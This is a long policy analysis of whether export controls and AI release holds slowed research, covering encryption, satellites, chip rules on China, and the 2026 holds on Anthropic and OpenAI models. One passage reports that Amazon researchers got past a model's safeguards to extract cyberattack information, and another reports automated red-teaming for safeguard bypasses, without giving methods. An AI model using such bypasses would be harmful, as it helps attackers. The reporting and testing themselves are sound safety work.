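Before 1996, US law classed encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits as munitions, so exporters needed permission from the State Department, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. In late 1996 the Clinton administration moved non-military encryption to the Commerce Department. Companies could then export 56-bit software if they submitted a plan for products with key recovery, which lets someone other than the user, such as an employer or the police, get the key. But 56-bit keys soon looked weak too, because in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found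 one in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

Officials heard early that the limits might do harm. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) summarises two reports from 1996. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended allowing exports of the 56-bit standard and gradually relaxing the other controls, but not abolishing them. A joint study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency found that American software still dominated world markets, but that the controls might have discouraged American companies from improving the security of their ordinary software. A company that wants to sell one version everywhere has little reason to build a feature it can't export.

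By May 1999, Hoffman's team at George Washington University had also counted 805 competing encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products from 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used strong encryption, and the team judged foreign and American products to be about equally good on average.

The German company Brokat scarcely existed in 1994, but by 1998 it had 250 employees and half of the European market for internet banking software. It broke into that market by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue, so the American companies lost a much larger business than the encryption business the rules covered.

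The survey shows that foreign companies could make strong encryption, but not that the controls caused them to. Demand for security was growing quickly with the internet, so companies might have made these products anyway. Hoffman and colleagues found most of the new products through web searches, so some may have been older products that earlier surveys had missed. They also didn't update the 1997 count of 963 American products, so their figures can't show whether the foreign share of products was growing. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work.

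Research on new encryption methods doesn't seem to have suffered much from export controls, or from government agencies' earlier attempts to keep such methods secret. Foreign researchers did not need American software to invent ciphers. In 1998 about ten of the fifteen designs entered in an American competition for a new encryption standard came mainly from outside the United States, and a Belgian design won in 2000.

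The Commerce Department dropped most of its restrictions on encryption exports on 14 January 2000. According to the *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), it kept a review of each product before sale, reports after export, and a licence process for strong encryption going to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern.

Many browsers and websites kept supporting weak, export-grade encryption long after the rules that created it had ended, so that they would work with old software. In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK, which tricked both sides of a connection into using a 512-bit public key, the largest size the old rules had allowed. Anyone could break such a key in a few hours with about $100 of rented computing, and roughly a third of secure websites would accept one. A similar attack called Logjam followed in May. American users were vulnerable too, although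 the government had meant to weaken only the products that foreigners used.

### Commercial satellites after 1999

In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral crashed just after take-off. Members of Congress later suspected that Loral and Hughes, another satellite maker, had helped China improve its rockets when they investigated failed launches. Congress responded by moving commercial satellites onto the US Munitions List from 15 March 1999. The State Department then had to license every foreign sale of a satellite or its parts under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which also cover missiles.

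American companies then lost a large share of the market, though estimates vary. The Aerospace Industries Association, an American trade body, put the US share of world satellite exports at 73% in 1995 and 25% in 2005. Ryan Zelnio, writing in *The Space Review* in 2006, put the American share of satellite manufacturing at an average of 83% before the change and 50% after it. Zelnio's averages are probably the better guide, because customers order only about 20 large commercial satellites in a typical year and a few contracts can greatly change a single year's share.

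In a 2007 survey by the Commerce Department and the Air Force, companies estimated that export controls had cost them about $2.35 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, or nearly $600 million a year. In a larger Commerce survey published in 2014, the estimates ranged from roughly $1 billion to $2 billion for 2009 to 2012. These figures are the companies' own guesses about sales they never made, and the companies wanted looser rules.

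The loss to research is harder to estimate, because few companies record the projects they never start. Assuming satellite makers would have put a tenth of the lost revenue into research, the 2007 survey implies that research spending fell short by about $60 million a year. That would matter to a small parts supplier, but it was tiny compared with US government spending on military satellites, which often went to the same companies.

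European companies used the rules as a selling point. The French company Alcatel Space, later part of Thales Alenia Space, offered a satellite that it said contained no parts covered by ITAR, so a Chinese rocket could launch it without American permission. One did so in July 2007. According to Zelnio, Alcatel's market share rose from about 10% in 1998 to about 20% in 2004. The European Space Agency also began funding European versions of parts that manufacturers had been buying from the United States. The rules therefore sped up some research, although much of it duplicated existing work.

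Avoiding American technology completely was difficult. US officials later concluded that some of the supposedly ITAR-free satellites contained controlled American parts, and Thales Alenia stopped offering the satellites around 2013.

The rules were not the only reason for the American decline. American manufacturers had done unusually well in the late 1990s, when they built large fleets of satellites for the phone companies Iridium and Globalstar. Both customers went bankrupt, and the end of the telecoms boom cut orders everywhere. European manufacturers had also been merging into larger companies with government support. But the dollar's sharp fall against the euro after 2002 should have helped American exporters. The rules probably explain much of the decline in sales to China and some of the decline elsewhere, but no study has cleanly separated the causes.

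In November 2014 most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's less strict list. Sales to China remained off limits.

### The chip rules in late 2026

The United States introduced controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022 to slow China's progress in AI, and closed loopholes in October 2023 and December 2024, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Since then, the United States has loosened the rules for some chips and tightened them for foreign data centres.

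The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security loosened export controls on chips to China in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Since 15 January 2026, officials have considered applications to export Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips to China case by case, rather than refusing them by default. The exporter must show that American customers won't have to wait longer as a result, and an American laboratory must test the chips. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States. Officials still refuse licences for stronger chips by default.

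Even so, China may receive few H200s. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them without explanation. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, those sales would amount to about 80,000 chips.

The tighter rules took effect on 19 November 2026. Before then, Chinese companies could rent American chips in other countries instead of importing them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a seller to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips,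 very few for training a frontier model. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, unless the buyer is an American company. Officials think chips are especially likely to leak to China from those countries. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, and some of those chips may have gone to China.

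### How much compute China has lost

Nobody publishes a full count of China's AI chips, and Chinese owners have become more secretive, so researchers have to estimate the total. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite photographs of one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. They estimated the buildings' power capacity from the number and size of the cooling units, then used that estimate and Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside.

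Cottier and Bye's central estimate is that the working chips at Horinger have the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. They expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei's chips are weaker, which they attribute to the export controls.

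A single site can't represent a country, and a developer can combine several sites. But the gap in new chip output is even wider. Somala and Bye (2026) conclude in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI's full report gives the underlying estimates.

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
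| Total compute, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Best Huawei chip and Nvidia's B300, trillion low-precision operations a second | 2,000 | 13,500 |
| Memory bandwidth of the same two chips, trillion bytes a second | 4 | 8 |

Licensed imports could narrow this gap quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, estimates that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could make for itself before 2028 or 2029. Actual sales seem to have been much smaller.

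### Have the controls helped Chinese chipmakers?

Huawei gains customers when Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia. In September, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company had shelved plans to sell its AI chips widely abroad because Chinese demand exceeded its supply. The satellite rules had helped Alcatel in Europe in much the same way.

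But the United States also restricts the equipment and parts Huawei needs to make chips, which it did not do to Alcatel's factories. China can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so its leading manufacturer fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as Nvidia's supplier, TSMC of Taiwan. High-bandwidth memory, which keeps an AI chip supplied with data, is an even tighter bottleneck. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. It expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

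Chinese manufacturing is weaker than its recent growth suggests. Huawei made about 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and should make nearly twice as many in 2026. However, its leading chip in 2025 contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, some of which it had stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of the 2026 chips still depend on foreign memory and that half use slower memory. The stockpile should run out during 2026.

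The controls have therefore given Chinese chipmakers a stronger reason to improve while making it harder for them to do so. So far, the added difficulty has outweighed the added incentive. That might change in the 2030s if Chinese companies learn to make chipmaking equipment themselves, in which case sales in their protected home market would have helped fund their success.

### Why Chinese models are not years behind

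Chinese models have trailed by less than a shortage of compute on this scale would suggest. DeepSeek passed OpenAI's first reasoning model within about four months, and in October 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was six to seven months behind on cyber capability. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, a developer with one-fourteenth of the leader's compute would have roughly what the leader had 1.9 years earlier, and a developer with one twenty-fifth would be 2.3 years behind.

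Part of the explanation is that the controls took a long time to have their full effect. Nvidia designed a chip for China, the H800, that stayed within the limits of the 2022 rules. DeepSeek used H800s for V3 and R1, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). Officials banned the H800 in October 2023, but companies kept the ones they had. R1's success in January 2025 is weak evidence that developers can do without American chips, because DeepSeek had them. Renting chips abroad also helped Chinese developers, at least until November 2026.

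Chinese developers can also learn from American models and published results. If this largely explains why export controls have delayed them less than expected, they would find it harder to pull ahead than to keep up, because they would have nobody more advanced to learn from.

The compute shortage probably encouraged some of DeepSeek's methods. A January 2025 article from the Brookings Institution argued that the controls might even be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use limited compute more efficiently. But DeepSeek published many of these methods, so American developers could use them on far more chips. Efficiency gains therefore make up for a shortage only until developers with more compute adopt the same methods.

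*U.S. Technological Containment* describes higher costs and more uncertainty for Chinese developers, and eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported in January that Chinese technology leaders were lowering expectations of overtaking the United States. Nobody has measured how good Chinese models would have been with free access to chips, so a six-month lag could mean that the controls had almost no effect, or that Chinese developers would otherwise have been level with US developers or ahead of them.

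The shortage may be worse for training than for serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's best chip, at an assumed price of $20,000, does less than a third as many calculations per dollar as Nvidia's B300 but moves about as much data per dollar. Data movement often limits how fast models generate answers, while training depends more on calculation and reliable software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least a few years. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* similarly reports that Chinese chips already run popular models but are only beginning to be used to train them. If so, the chip controls hold back Chinese research more than Chinese products, whereas a release hold affects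 products first.

### Did the controls slow American companies?

Export controls hurt American suppliers financially, according to the most detailed econometric evidence. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) studied American companies whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls. These suppliers became more likely to stop selling to Chinese customers, including ones the government had not targeted, and the study found no sign that they replaced the lost customers with partners at home or in friendly countries. The suppliers lost $130 billion in stock market value in total, and their profits and employment fell. The study covers export controls on many technologies, so the total doesn't measure the effect of the AI chip rules alone.

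A later version by Crosignani and colleagues concludes that the controls impose large costs on the companies whose technology they are supposed to protect. It also finds that Chinese firms respond strategically. One obvious response is to buy from suppliers not subject to American law, which would make the American companies' loss larger than China's.

It's less clear that these losses have reduced research. The footnotes of *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cite two studies from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. One warns that losing the Chinese market takes away revenue that pays for American research, but the other found no harm to innovation at thirty semiconductor firms. The second result is plausible for Nvidia, which expected export restrictions to cost it $8 billion of sales in a single quarter of 2025 but had more demand elsewhere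 than it could easily meet. The loss would have hurt a chipmaker with idle factories much more.

Because chips are scarce, the controls may even have slightly helped American AI developers. Every advanced chip that Nvidia can't sell in China is available to another buyer, and the January 2026 rule expressly forbids exports that would delay American orders. The internal frontier is probably in American laboratories, so the policy that slowed its followers may have sped it up slightly.

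### The three cases side by side

| | Encryption | Satellites | AI chips for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest period | Until January 2000 | March 1999 to November 2014 | Since October 2022 |
| Who probably slowed | American software companies, in adding security features | American satellite makers and their suppliers | Chinese AI developers, and Chinese chipmakers that need foreign equipment |
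| Who probably sped up | Foreign security companies such as Brokat | Alcatel Space and European parts makers | Chinese chip designers in some respects, and perhaps American AI developers |
| How long before a foreign substitute took a large share of sales | About four years | About six years | Huawei already sells all it can make, but total output may stay far behind until 2030 |
| Main doubt | The internet was growing anyway | The telecoms market collapsed at the same time | Nobody knows how good Chinese models would otherwise be |

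How quickly a substitute appeared depended mostly on how hard the product was to make. A few good programmers could write strong encryption from published research. Building satellites took factories and experience, which Europe already had. Advanced chips require machines and materials that only a handful of companies can produce, and the United States persuaded or compelled several of those companies to cooperate.

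AI models are closer to encryption in this respect, at least for customers. A foreign company that can't buy the best American model can download a Chinese one that is some months behind.

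## What happened when AI models were held back from release?

OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for most of 2019. In 2026, three more release holds followed in less than five months, one by Anthropic, one by order of the US government and one at the government's request. None of the four holds stopped a developer from training its next model, and later models came out about as quickly as before. But the 2026 holds lasted between two and fifteen weeks, which is too short to detect a moderate slowdown. China has restricted deployment for longer, requiring approval for public AI services since 2023 without restricting research. For most of the next two years, its developers gained on the leaders.

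### GPT-2, 2019

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, it published only the smallest of four versions, with about a twelfth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) as the largest. GPT-2 could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of fairly convincing prose. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, expected the technology to be good enough for disinformation within a year or two. OpenAI planned a "staged release", with time between versions for people to study the effects, and would share the model privately with some research partners.

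OpenAI published the second version in May, the third in August and the full model on 5 November. By then others had built their own. On 22 August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, published a model as large as OpenAI's full model. They had followed OpenAI's description and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Their release came six months after OpenAI's announcement and almost 11 weeks before OpenAI released the full model. Also in August, Nvidia described a language model more than five times as large.

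OpenAI's researchers had the full GPT-2 model while its public release was on hold. GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with more than a hundred times as many parameters. It came 15 months after GPT-2, which had come eight months after the first GPT. The hold probably didn't cause the longer gap, because OpenAI wasn't selling language models in 2019 and so lost no sales that could have funded GPT-3. GPT-3's much larger size is a better explanation.

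### Claude Mythos Preview, February to June 2026

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). The company had first spent 24 hours checking that the model was unlikely to damage its internal systems, a precaution it had not taken before. Tests then showed that, without human help, Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write programs to exploit them. Mainly for this reason, Anthropic decided not to offer the model to the public. Nobody ordered the hold, and the company's own safety policy didn't require it.

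On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and gave selected organisations access to find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 others. Some partners develop AI models, but the terms allowed them to use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in 15 countries, bringing the total to roughly 200 (Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026)).

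Anthropic released a comparable model in two forms on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, which is available to everyone, has safeguards that pass risky requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, which is available to Glasswing partners, is the same model without some of those safeguards. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases, and charged less than half as much for it. Anthropic's staff had been using a model of this strength for 15 weeks before the public could, and for six of those weeks Anthropic had not officially confirmed that it existed.

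Anthropic kept releasing other models during the hold. Its best public model in early April was Opus 4.6, and by 9 June it had released Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Meanwhile, it was training the successor to Mythos Preview, and its researchers were using Mythos Preview in their work.

The hold took some people away from other projects. In the month before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic moved staff from several teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards, according to its report *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A hold can free engineers who would otherwise run a product, but the developer also needs engineers if it has to make the model safer before release. Anthropic did not say how many people moved or whether any of them had been working on stronger models, so the move could have slowed its research a good deal or hardly at all.

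### The export order of 12 June

The US government stopped Fable 5's release three days after the model became available. On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told senior officials that Amazon's researchers had got past the model's safeguards and obtained information about cyberattacks. The next day the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. A person familiar with the company said Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply (Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model*).

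The two sides disagreed about whether the order was necessary. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had first asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. Anthropic considered the flaw minor. It later tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all could produce the one working attack in Amazon's report.

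The order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from all customers. Its other models stayed available.

#### Could Anthropic's own researchers still use the models?

Unlike the other 2026 holds, this one also restricted research, because it expressly covered Anthropic's foreign employees (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)). American employees could legally keep using the models, but Anthropic did not announce whether they did, and separating the two groups may have been hard. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advice to companies from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that such an order can also cover internal tools and software agents that pass a foreign employee's requests to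 the restricted model. A company whose researchers share such tools might find it simplest to switch the model off for all its researchers.

The 1.8-fold speed-up METR measured with Fable 5 gives a rough idea of how much research time Anthropic could have lost. If every researcher had lost that speed-up, they would have done 10 days' worth of work during the 18 days of the order, a loss of eight days. The true loss was probably much smaller. Most research involves more than the one kind of task METR tested, and the order named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so foreign staff could still use Opus 4.8 and perhaps Mythos Preview.

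The dispute also took up managers' and engineers' time. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington and trained a new safeguard that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Nearly a week into the order, many employees still didn't understand the reason for it, according to NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*, which is based on reporting by The New York Times.

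#### How the order ended

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to watch for security problems and fix them, report malicious use to officials and contribute to standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to set aside compute for government testing. These promises could delay later releases, and the testing will use some compute that could have gone to research.

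Anthropic launched another model, Claude Sonnet 5, at about the same time, and its *Newsroom* lists the launch beside the return of Fable 5. The 18-day order against two other models did not stop the company from finishing Sonnet 5.

The order was short, but foreign governments reacted strongly to it. Politicians in France and Britain argued that their countries could no longer depend on American models. As RUSI notes, a group of companies including BAE Systems had just announced plans for a British frontier model, and the European Commission had proposed measures to build up European AI. Those plans must have been under way before 12 June, but the order gave their supporters a good argument. The satellite rules of 1999 similarly encouraged Europe to pay for its own versions of American parts.

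### GPT-5.6, June and July

On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, a family of three models, but at the government's request it gave them only to a small group of partners. These were about 20 companies that the government had approved (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) calls the limited release a short-term step and objects to making it routine. Everyone else got access on 9 July.

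It is less clear who decided on this limit than it was in June. OpenAI described the limit as voluntary. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) quotes critics who saw it as an informal licensing system with no published rules. When the public release went ahead, a source told Axios that the government had given OpenAI permission, but a White House official replied that companies didn't need it (Axios, *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*). An executive order of 2 June had set up only voluntary checks and ruled out compulsory licences. Still, the government had just forced the best model of OpenAI's main rival off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to agree to a request.

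The arrangement restricted customers and did not mention OpenAI's staff or training, unlike the training pauses OpenAI made the same year. OpenAI released the models publicly 13 days after the announcement, although it had been showing them to officials for a month before that. Some of the wait was useful to OpenAI because it had planned two more weeks of testing by people trying to defeat the safeguards.

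The safety work probably took little compute away from research. OpenAI reported using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, to search automatically for ways around the safeguards. That equals about 970 A100s running for a month, a tiny fraction of what a frontier developer owns.

GPT-5.6 also gives some idea of how much holding back Mythos slowed a close rival. OpenAI reported that its largest version, Sol, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of skill at attacking software, and wrote only about a third as many tokens. OpenAI announced this 80 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which OpenAI couldn't use as an ordinary customer. Sol still seemed slightly behind Mythos 5, and one benchmark can't show that two models are equal. But OpenAI must have started work on Sol well before April. As with GPT-2, the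 hold did little to delay a competent rival already working on the same problem.

### Did the holds delay later models?

Release dates after the holds show no sign of a delay. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 within 161 days of Fable 5's first release. In 2025, it took 186 days to go from Opus 4 to 4.1 and then 4.5. Anthropic also lowered its price from $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1 to $40 for Fable 5.2 (Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*). OpenAI moved from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 Astra less than 19 weeks after it opened GPT-5.6 to the public.

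Companies choose version numbers partly for marketing, so two upgrades in one year may not represent the same amount of progress as two in another. But the available evidence on the laboratories' internal models supports the same conclusion. Anthropic had new internal models in August, September and November 2026, and the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss had sped up sharply since February.

This evidence would look much the same if the holds had slowed research a little. Epoch AI scored the best model of April 2024 at about 127 on its capabilities index and the best model of November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at 154. That is a gain of about 1.4 points a month, almost twice the pace of the previous two years. The table uses this rate to estimate how much progress each hold could have delayed.

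| Hold | Length | Normal progress in that time | Loss if research slowed by a tenth | Loss if research stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, limited release to public release | 13 days | 0.6 points | 0.06 points | 0.6 points |
| Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 18 days | 0.8 points | 0.08 points | 0.8 points |
| Mythos Preview, first internal use to the release of Fable 5 | 105 days | 4.8 points | 0.5 points | 4.8 points |

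Epoch AI's margin of error for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4, about seven points. If all of Anthropic's research had stopped during the export order, the lost progress would have been less than an eighth of that range. At 1.4 points a month, a 10% slowdown in research would take about four years to add up to seven points, and a 50% slowdown would take about ten months. Combining the scores of many models would let an analyst detect somewhat smaller effects, but not the effect of a two-week hold.

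The uneven pace of progress makes the effect of the Mythos hold harder to judge. On Anthropic's own version of the index, the company's best models had been improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the period before Mythos Preview as they had earlier, depending on which model marks the start of the faster period. Few of Anthropic's benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview well. Anthropic credited the acceleration to specific advances by its human researchers. The acceleration came before the hold, so the hold can't have caused it. But it means there is no reliable forecast of where Anthropic's next models should have been, and a later model could score below the new trend and still above the old one.

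Timing also makes the holds' effect on research hard to measure. The models released in the summer of 2026 were already in development when the holds began, so any damage to research would have appeared later, in models whose experiments the holds had disrupted. By then other things had changed, including each company's compute.

These holds were also too short to show whether a restriction can slow research by cutting off money, which is the most plausible way it could. Anthropic's revenue kept growing through the Mythos hold and the export order, and investors still bought its shares in November. They had seen the government end a hold in under three weeks, so they had little reason to expect a long one.

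A small sign that serving models competes with training for chips comes from Anthropic's handling of Fable 5. Anthropic had planned to drop the model from its subscriptions after two weeks because it was unsure it had the computing capacity to serve everyone. After GPT-5.6 came out, Anthropic decided in July to keep Fable 5 in its more expensive plans. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributed the change to competition from GPT-5.6 and perhaps from Kimi 3, a Chinese model, and wondered whether Anthropic would have to cut back its training to find the chips. He was guessing, but his reasoning fits the chip shortage, and it implies that releasing Fable 5 may have taken more compute from Anthropic's research than withholding it did.

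### China's approval system

China has restricted the release of AI services for longer than any of these holds lasted. Its interim rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. A company that offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, and in practice it needs their approval before launching. The rules exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop the technology without offering it to the public in China.

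Baidu, the Chinese search company, had to wait longest among the early applicants. It presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023, but could offer it only to invited users until officials approved a first group of services on 31 August, five and a half months later. Most of that wait came before the final rules took effect. Baidu's researchers evidently kept working, since the company announced an improved model, Ernie 3.5, in June, during the wait, and Ernie 4.0 in October, less than seven weeks after the approval.

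Later applicants also faced delays. In 2024 an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that the company had failed on its first attempt without a clear explanation, and that the whole process took months. The officials mostly checked whether a service gave politically acceptable answers, so a developer could often resolve their objections by filtering its chatbot's answers, without changing how it trained the underlying model. By the end of 2024 they had registered 302 services, 238 of them that year.

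Chinese models improved quickly under this system, as Epoch AI's scores show.

| End of month | Best Chinese model | Score | Best model anywhere | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Qwen-14B | 112.0 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | 13.8 |
| June 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 | 125.5 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 132.3 | 6.8 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 139.3 | o1 | 142.3 | 3.0 |
| July 2025 | Qwen3-235B | 145.3 | o3-pro | 148.8 | 3.5 |
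| December 2025 | Qwen3-Max | 145.3 | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 8.7 |

Between September 2023 and July 2025, the best Chinese score rose by 33 points and the best score anywhere rose by 23. The starting Chinese score is probably too low, because it comes from Qwen-14B, a fairly small model, and Epoch AI's data leave out Baidu's models. But the best Chinese score still rose by 28 points in 20 months if measured from Yi-34B, which came out in November 2023 and scored 117.5.

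The approval system may still have slowed Chinese research somewhat. Chinese developers could learn from the leaders, and nobody knows how fast they would have caught up without the rules. The gap widened again in late 2025, but the approval system is an unlikely cause because it had been in place for more than two years by then. The shortage of American chips, or a particularly good few months for Google and OpenAI, is a more likely explanation.

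China's rules were also a fairly light restriction. A developer lost some months of sales and then could sell in a large market where ChatGPT and Claude were not officially available. Many Chinese developers published their models' weights as well, so people could use the models without the developer's chatbot. DeepSeek hardly needed revenue from the public, since the hedge fund that founded it paid for its research. A rule that kept every new model off the market for years would be much harder on developers that depend on sales, and neither China nor the United States has tried one.

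## What do developers do with models they have not released?

Developers use unreleased models to help build the next ones, and a hold on release doesn't prevent this. In November 2026, the best internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly two to five months of progress ahead of the models those companies sold. AI was clearly speeding up research inside both companies, probably by less than a factor of two, though nobody had measured the effect well.

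### How far ahead are the internal models?

In December 2026, Kaplan published charts of the scores of Anthropic's released and unreleased models on the company's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. The table uses the scores 机器之心 reported from these charts and compares each internal model with the best Claude model the public could use that month.

| Month in 2026 | Best public Claude model | Score | Internal model's score | Gap |
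|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | Fable 5.1 | 174.6 | 175.8 | 1.2 |
| September | Opus 5.5 | 177.4 | 181.8 | 4.4 |
| November | Fable 5.2 | 179.4 | 186.3 | 6.9 |

The gap grew from about one point to almost seven in three months, although no government order was delaying Claude's release. That can happen when research speeds up and each release takes as long to prepare as before. But these are only three pairs of scores from one company, and Anthropic may have had other internal models that it left off the charts.

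How many months the 6.9-point gap in November represents depends on the rate of progress used. Fable 5 scored 169.9 in June, and Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The public models therefore gained about 1.9 points a month, and at that pace 6.9 points would take between three and four months. The internal models gained about 3.5 points a month from August to November, which would make the gap about two months. Pretraining loss suggests a longer lead of between four and five months, because the November model's loss was 0.012 lower than Fable 5.2's and the public models had taken five months to improve by 0.013.

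OpenAI's lead looks similar. On the company's own code, its unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. That difference equals just over two months of progress at the pace Cotra and Denain estimated for 2026.

People who work with these models describe a larger gap. More than two dozen sources told Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. The sources may have had particular skills in mind. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an index that combines many benchmarks can easily understate a large gain in one subject.

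The index can understate a model's value for AI research in the same way. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it did not plan to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* puts Model 2 only 1.5 points ahead on the index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. The older Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, even though Anthropic considers Mythos 5 about as strong or stronger in most respects, so a difference of four or five points may mean little, but Model 2's lead of about twelve points over Mythos 5 is harder to dismiss. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic didn't bother to give Model 2 the general skills that customers would want.

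Companies keep models internal for very different lengths of time. OpenAI spent six months on safety work and other preparation before it released GPT-4. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for 15 weeks before the public could use a comparable model. Fortune (2026) reported that outsiders first heard of Mythos Preview from a data leak about a month into that period. Model 2 may never be released.

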